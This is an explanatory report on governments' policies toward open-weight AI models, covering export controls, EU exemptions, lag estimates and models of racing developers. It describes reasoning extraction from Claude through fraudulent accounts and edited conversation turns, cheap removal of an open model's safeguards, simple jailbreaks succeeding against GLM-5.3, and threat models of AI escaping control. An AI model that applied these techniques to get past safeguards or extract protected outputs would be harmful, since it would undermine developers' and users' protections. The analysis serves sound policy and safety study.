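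A listing wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading a model. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model during the July break-in even though Zhipu was already on the list. American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can get freely. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

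The most obvious way to restrict AI development is to control access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) says the companies had exploited this gap in earlier controls for years. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the restrictions also cover servers. The rule affects who can train the next model but does not restrict weights that are already public.

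Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. Zhou describes two proposals:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others. It would also cover models that someone had substantially derived from them, for instance by fine-tuning or distillation.

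Both were still proposals in mid-October. Rules like these can affect the private market too, because a software company that sells to the government may avoid Chinese models in all its products to be safe. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

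On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China announced the results of a seven-month investigation in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

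The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can often change models much faster than a carrier can replace its radio masts, and a supplier can't switch off weights that a customer already holds. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace once someone has modified it, renamed it and built it into another product. They also point out that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so models that are free now may not remain so.

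The committees also warn about hacking. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but a gap of about five months is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven months. The more worrying finding is that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can remove the new model's safeguards.

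That danger doesn't depend on where the model was made, since an equally capable American open model would give criminals the same help. Yet the first group of recommendations in the committees' report is about building an American alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked Trump to back low-cost American models. American open models would reduce dependence on China and might contain fewer hidden flaws that serve Beijing, but they would do little to prevent misuse.

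### Accusations of distillation

The committees claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

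These numbers measure how much the companies allegedly collected, but not how much it helped them. The most useful material is probably a model's reasoning, the steps it writes down on the way to an answer, because a student model can learn the method as well as the result. A few hundred thousand good examples could help a student model more than millions of routine ones. But Chinese developers also publish original research on making training cheaper, and distillation can't give them the chips to train a model with trillions of weights.

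Zhou describes new defences that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. The company stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting reasoning, and kept older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also built a system to detect bulk copying, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90% to 99%, but also reduced its revenue and caused some disruption for legitimate customers. David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

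If Chinese models now fall further behind, that would support the committees' claim. But the chip rule came only a month after these defences, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes both as hurting Chinese developers at the same time.

Some American politicians have also proposed legal safe harbours, which protect developers from certain lawsuits if they meet set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would have protected developers of AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, as long as the developers disclosed how their models worked and where they failed. A similar rule for open weights could protect a developer that had tested its model properly before someone else modified and misused it. That would answer a common objection to SB 1047, but victims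 might then be able to sue only the person who misused the model, whom they may be unable to find.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act gives developers of open models lighter duties. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training data, keep technical documentation for regulators, and give information to businesses that build on the model. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these last two duties. Lawmakers reasoned that outsiders can already learn much of the required technical information from a published model, but that published weights reveal little about the training data.

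To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence has such a condition, so the model probably wouldn't qualify.

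The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, although developers can try to show that theirs is an exception, and the Commission can designate others. A common estimate of the calculations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at:

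6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These requirements apply to both open and closed models.

The lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that developers need to deal with a model's risks before release because the measures the law requires may be harder to take afterwards. They also named dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control or copy themselves. The Act therefore requires something close to the safety tests that Amodei proposed in July.

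The EU has an exemption similar to the one the US discarded. Its voluntary code of practice for AI companies waives the security commitments for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. How well European rules protect closed models therefore depends partly on how capable the best open model is, whichever country it comes from.

### Independence from foreign suppliers

France shaped the European rules partly to protect Mistral, the Paris company that became Europe's best-known AI developer by publishing its models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, campaigned against strict rules. The final law kept binding duties but included the open-source exemption.

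In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the text of the AI Act, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, without open weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. A year later, Emmanuel Macron urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Mistral runs the chatbot as a service, so switching to it would make users less dependent on America but wouldn't give them any model weights. French governments seem to care more about having a French supplier than about having open models.

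Switzerland has come closer to full openness. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the same estimate, training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Apertus is far behind frontier models, but a Swiss hospital or court can run it without a foreign supplier and check what data it was trained on. Its developers still relied on Nvidia chips to train it.

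India has adopted and built open models. Less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, the minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. The government has also set aside about $1.25 billion for AI, some of it to subsidise chips for local developers. Sarvam, one of the startups it supports, has published models that work in many Indian languages.

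Closed developers can meet part of this demand by running their models in data centres inside a customer's country. But the June 2026 order against Fable showed the limits of this arrangement, because the US government was able to cut off foreign users of an American model within days. A government that worries about such an order may prefer a weaker model if it can be sure of keeping it.

### Does a government's view of catastrophe predict its policy?

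| Government | Stated view of catastrophic risk | Stance on openness | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI must stay under human control, and loss of control is a danger | Promotes open releases but is building export controls | Users and influence abroad |
| United States | Cyber and biological risks need testing, but fear mustn't slow AI down | Promotes American open models and distrusts Chinese ones | Competition with China |
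| European Union | The law names biological weapons and loss of control | Lighter duties, except for models with systemic risk | Common safety rules for its market |
| France | Accepts that catastrophe is possible but stresses opportunity | Favours open models and lighter rules | A strong French supplier |
| Switzerland | Accepts that catastrophe is possible | Helps pay for fully open models | Independence and transparency |
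| India | Accepts that catastrophe is possible but puts development first | Hosts and pays for open models | Independence and local languages |

A government's entry in the first column does little to predict its entry in the second. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, all six governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A warning they all signed can't explain why their policies differ. Signing was also a diplomatic act, and a government may sign a warning that few of its officials take seriously.

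The EU offers the strongest evidence that governments' concern about AI risk is linked to restrictions on open models, because its lawmakers named catastrophic dangers and then withdrew the open-source exemption from the models most likely to cause them. The evidence from China is weaker. Its leaders talked more about loss of control in the months before they drafted export controls, but Arcesati notes that it is unclear whether the controls reflect concern about AI's behaviour or about leaking technology. In the United States, official attitudes to risk changed greatly, but the legal status of open releases did not.

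A country's position in the race fits these policies better. France, Switzerland and India all trail the leaders and support open models, and the US government's support grew as Chinese open models spread. But six governments are too few to prove a pattern, and France is also part of the EU. Strategy and fear are also hard to tell apart at the frontier, because the models that give a country the biggest advantage are usually the most dangerous to publish. If the Chinese government blocked the release of a model that was dangerous but no better than those its rivals had already published, fear would be the more likely explanation.

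## Why does fear of AI not settle the question of openness?

People who fear an AI catastrophe may have different events in mind, and publishing a model's weights can make one of them more likely and another less likely. Two people who are equally worried about AI can therefore disagree about the same release. They may also disagree because they expect different things to happen if the developer keeps the model closed.

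### The same fear, opposite conclusions

In a simple model, the effect of release on total risk is the sum of the risks of misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, each multiplied by the proportion by which release would change it. The effect therefore depends on how release changes each risk as well as on how large the risks are.

Suppose A and B each think there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years. They agree that if developers published the most capable models, catastrophic misuse would become a fifth more likely and a lasting concentration of power a fifth less likely, while the risk of losing control would stay the same. They disagree only about which catastrophe to expect. These numbers are invented:

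| Risk | Effect of release | A's estimate | Change for A | B's estimate | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Up by a fifth | 12% | +2.4 points | 2% | +0.4 points |
| Loss of control | None | 6% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Concentration of power | Down by a fifth | 2% | -0.4 points | 12% | -2.4 points |
| **Total** | | **20%** | **+2 points** | **20%** | **-2 points** |

A thinks release would raise the danger from 20% to 22%, and B thinks it would lower it to 18%.

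Suppose that alarming news doubles all their estimates. A now expects release to add 4 points of danger, and B expects it to remove 4. Both have more reason to care about the question, but neither changes sides. Convincing people that AI is twice as dangerous may therefore only strengthen their existing views on openness.

People can also disagree about the effects of release. If A decided that open weights helped safety researchers enough to cut the risk of losing control by a third, or 2 points, A would have no reason left to object. B would have no reason left to support release if B decided that open weights made developers race harder and raised the same risk by a third.

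These disagreements predate today's open models. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a split over openness within the AI safety community and thought many people were right to fear concentrated power. Dario Amodei's warnings about engineered viruses resemble A's view, and Vitalik Buterin's warnings about central control resemble B's. Yann LeCun doesn't expect a catastrophe, but his priorities are closer to B's. In a remark quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he rated the social dangers of proprietary AI considerably higher than any catastrophe from the misuse of open models.

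The model leaves out the everyday benefits of openness, such as cheaper software, which could outweigh a small increase in danger. It also treats the three catastrophes as separate, although one could lead to another. For example, a government trying to seize power with AI might lose control of the AI.

### How two strong links can look like a weak one

These differences could explain why general worry about AI seems to predict views on openness so poorly. Among 150 hypothetical people, 100 see misuse as the main danger from AI and 50 see concentration of power. Half of each group is worried enough to expect a catastrophe. The unworried decide about openness on other grounds, such as the price of software or the risk of ordinary scams.

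| | Favour open models | Oppose open models |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse group, worried | 10 | 40 |
| Misuse group, unworried | 40 | 10 |
| Power group, worried | 20 | 5 |
| Power group, unworried | 5 | 20 |
| **All worried people** | **30** | **45** |
| **All unworried people** | **45** | **30** |

The correlation between worry and support for open models is -0.6 in the misuse group and 0.6 in the power group. Across all 150 people it is -0.2, so a researcher who asked only how worried they were might conclude that fear of AI had little to do with views on openness. If the two groups were the same size, the overall correlation would be zero.

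The University College London survey of AI researchers found that respondents differ in what worries them most, but its published results don't show whether those with different worries also disagree about open models.

### What happens if the developer doesn't publish

A expects the release to add 2 points of danger, assuming that without it nobody could download an equally capable model during the five years. If another developer would publish one six months later, the release makes a difference for only 6 of the 60 months. If the danger is the same in every month, the effect shrinks to a tenth, so A expects 0.2 points more danger and B expects 0.2 points less. They still disagree, but A might now accept the release for its benefits to research.

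The danger may vary from month to month, though, because attackers could do most of their damage soon after they get a new capability, before defenders have adapted. If half of the extra misuse came in those six months, A would still expect about 1.2 points of extra danger.

The adjustment also works better for one developer's decision than for a rule that covers all developers. If every developer expects a rival to publish soon anyway, they may all publish and so prove each other right. A global rule would stop the rivals too, so its effect could last much longer than six months.

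Hedlin applies this reasoning to American policy. He argues that if the United States gave up on open models, Chinese ones would keep spreading, and some might be more dangerous. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also wants the United States to share with China methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

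Hedlin's plan could improve the models that most businesses use, but a criminal could still download the least safe model available. The plan would substantially reduce misuse only if developers everywhere adopted the safer methods, or if the American models became so popular that others stopped publishing rivals.

### How far behind are open models?

The size of the adjustment depends on the lag, and estimates of the lag differ because researchers measure different abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for the earlier closed models that a new open model matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February. DeepSeek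 V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

A harder test measured how far each model could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who respond to an attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

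In 2025 AISI had found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones at hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed somewhat. But in April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and the July tests couldn't show how soon open models would match them.

The research group Epoch AI found that, from January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. It measured general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. To allow for chance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations.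 The average lag rose to six months if the open model's score had to be higher outright.

| Ability measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
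| Index of hacking ability, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

The furniture result comes from Epoch AI's collection of research on open models, and the last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though it didn't express its result in months.

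Open models may lag further behind than the general index shows. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers focus on improving scores on public tests. Closed labs also withhold some of their best models, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

In the 60-month example, if open models lag by four to seven months, publishing the best closed model would have about 7% to 12% of the effect it would have if no open model ever caught up. But these figures don't measure how much difference the leading open developer's own releases make. If Zhipu had kept GLM-5.3 private, the delay would have depended on how soon another company published an equally good model. If all the leading open developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow.

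### Judging what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues designed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of a release. It has six steps. One of the cases they worked through in February 2024 was the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat. Hackers, small groups or states could use a model to search software for flaws. Their resources differ greatly, so an analysis should specify which of them it covers.
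2. Assess the risk without open models. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers could already automate much of the search with free tools.
3. Assess existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in several layers, search for flaws themselves and reward outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Closed developers could monitor their users, but they would struggle to tell a criminal from a security tester.
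5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep having better tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Evidence from 2026 changes the fourth step most. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but Epoch AI also found reason for concern. In October it reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser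 into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't received them yet.

The Firefox result also weakens the fifth step. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so defenders need to both write updates and deliver them quickly. A critic quoted by The Next Web pointed out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

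Some of the original analysis has held up better. Defenders did have stronger tools for a while, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations before comparable open models appeared. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

It is harder to tell how much damage open models have added. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Lambert saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Attackers and defenders also use closed models, so the disclosures don't show what open ones contributed. The 2024 conclusion that open models add little cyber risk now looks doubtful, but nobody can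 work out how much harm they add from a model's test scores.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to fake sexual images of real people, they reached a very different conclusion, finding a considerable marginal risk and clear harm to victims. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let people with no skill make them, and some of the models ran on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against versions tailored to this purpose and removing the images from websites, since nobody could withdraw the general models.

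In the three-risk model, the framework helps estimate how much release changes the risk of misuse. It doesn't include a way to weigh that change against the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out AI takeover as speculative. A and B could therefore agree about all six steps and still disagree about whether to publish.

### Short-run benefits and long-run dangers

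The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could be good in the short run and dangerous later. He wrote mainly about developers who promptly publish their code, algorithms and scientific ideas, so only part of his analysis applies to model weights.

In the short run, publishing existing work lets more people use it at almost no extra cost, and he expected nearly any increase in openness to be beneficial. He was less sure about the long run. Companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from their discoveries, but researchers who share their work waste less time repeating what others have done.

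Bostrom distinguished two long-run problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such AI to use it for the common good.

He thought openness would make the control problem harder by making the race between developers closer. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system. If a rival is three months behind, the leader can't do that work without losing its lead. A safety method that made the AI a hundred times slower would be just as hard to adopt.

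Openness could also help with control by letting outsiders check a developer's work. Bostrom suspected that developers fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, since they get less feedback on safety. But he doubted that having many AI systems would restrain any one of them. If developers all build on the same code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together. This applies to open weights, since thousands of products can run on copies of one model.

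Bostrom thought openness would have mixed effects on the political problem. It would make a small group less likely to take all the benefits of AI, but it would also make it harder for the world to reach what he calls a singleton, a world order in which one decision-making body can solve global problems. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers is more likely to contain one that uses it. He concluded that a closer race probably increased the overall risk of human extinction, though he called his analysis tentative.

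People could accept all of this and be equally afraid of AI, yet still disagree because of their values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might favour openness because it could bring life-extending AI sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about preventing extinction.

Bostrom also considered a developer that starts out open and stops sharing as AI becomes dangerous, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders discussed in their early emails. This could bring the short-run benefits of openness without the later race. But he pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing at any time, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

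His argument about racing seems weaker for open weights than for open research, because people who download a model several months behind the frontier don't catch up with the leader. But the current lag is about as long as the safety work in his example, so if the leader paused for six months, anyone might be able to download a model as good as its own.

### A model of teams racing to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about racing mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

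A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by lowering its safety level.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

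Every team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the results under three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
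| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. A team that knows nothing has little to gain from cutting corners, while a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. Making all capabilities public is often the least safe condition. In the last row, however, where enmity is low and ability matters less, public information is safer than private information because a leader with a comfortable lead can see that it has time to be careful.

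Openness in this model means knowing how capable rivals are, not having their weights. Published weights would affect the race differently, because they could shrink the leader's lead. With public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1 give a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If open weights helped the rival halve that lead, the chance would rise to 70%.

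But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technology can build trust and so reduce enmity. If enmity fell by half as well, the chance of disaster would return to 40%. So even within the model, someone who fears a race could argue for or against publishing, depending on which effect they expect to be larger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager questioned the model's assumptions that the most capable team always wins when safety levels are equal and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their version, luck also affects who wins. If luck matters a great deal, cutting corners on safety isn't worth the danger, and the race is safe under all three conditions. As ability matters more, private information is the most dangerous condition at first. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when ability almost entirely determines who wins.

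They point out that leading AI labs publish results about their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety research, contrary to the original model's prediction. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any such model, including their own, and want researchers to test the assumptions against real races. Neither model is therefore good evidence for or against open weights, though both help show what the answer depends on.

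### Trust in whoever keeps the weights

Someone who wants a model kept closed has to trust the people who keep it. Suppose A stops trusting AI companies and now puts the risk from concentrated power at 12% instead of 2%. A is more afraid of AI overall, with total estimated risk up from 20% to 30%, but no longer objects to release, because release would now reduce the risk from concentrated power by as much as it increases the risk from misuse.

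Trust in a company can also affect how much protection people expect from its closed models. Someone who thinks the company will drop its safeguards when profits are at stake will expect little benefit from keeping the weights private.

People may also trust companies and governments to different degrees. Bostrom thought that if labs were open about their systems' capabilities, governments could more easily see when to take control. But he thought publishing the science and code would make government control harder by spreading development more widely. Someone who trusts governments more than companies might therefore want labs to disclose what their AI can do without publishing how it works. Bostrom didn't think government control was clearly good or bad, since that depends partly on who would otherwise hold the technology.

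The positions of several people in this debate are consistent with whom they trusted, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who trusted the American government, and Jeremy Howard and Buterin, who distrusted central control. These cases suggest that trust matters, but they were chosen because the people's views are unusual or well known, so they can't show how much trust matters in general.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

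Researchers have tested parts of these explanations, but mostly the parts about AI and not the parts about people's reasons.

| Explanation | What researchers have tested | What only fits the cases |
|---|---|---|
| People fear different catastrophes | Surveys show that their greatest worries differ | That this leads them to different views on openness |
| A similar open model will arrive anyway | AISI and Epoch AI have measured the lag | That the lag changes people's views |
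| People disagree about marginal risk | Tests show what some open models can do, mainly in hacking | That better evidence would bring the two sides together |
| Openness makes the race closer | Researchers have worked out the mathematics, but not tested it on open weights | That fear of a race makes people oppose release |
| People trust different institutions | None of the research described here | That trust explains who favours open models |

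The three-risk model is especially easy to fit to cases, because anyone who knows a person's stance on openness can choose three percentages that would produce it. Matching the views of Amodei or Buterin is therefore weak support for the model. A person's stance on openness may also shape which risks they worry about. Someone who already likes open source for other reasons might come to see concentrated power as the main danger, and someone who already distrusts it might dwell on misuse.

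Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten is somewhat better evidence, because he weighed each danger separately and explained why he came to worry less about openness while still fearing an AI takeover. But he is one person describing his own reasons, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.
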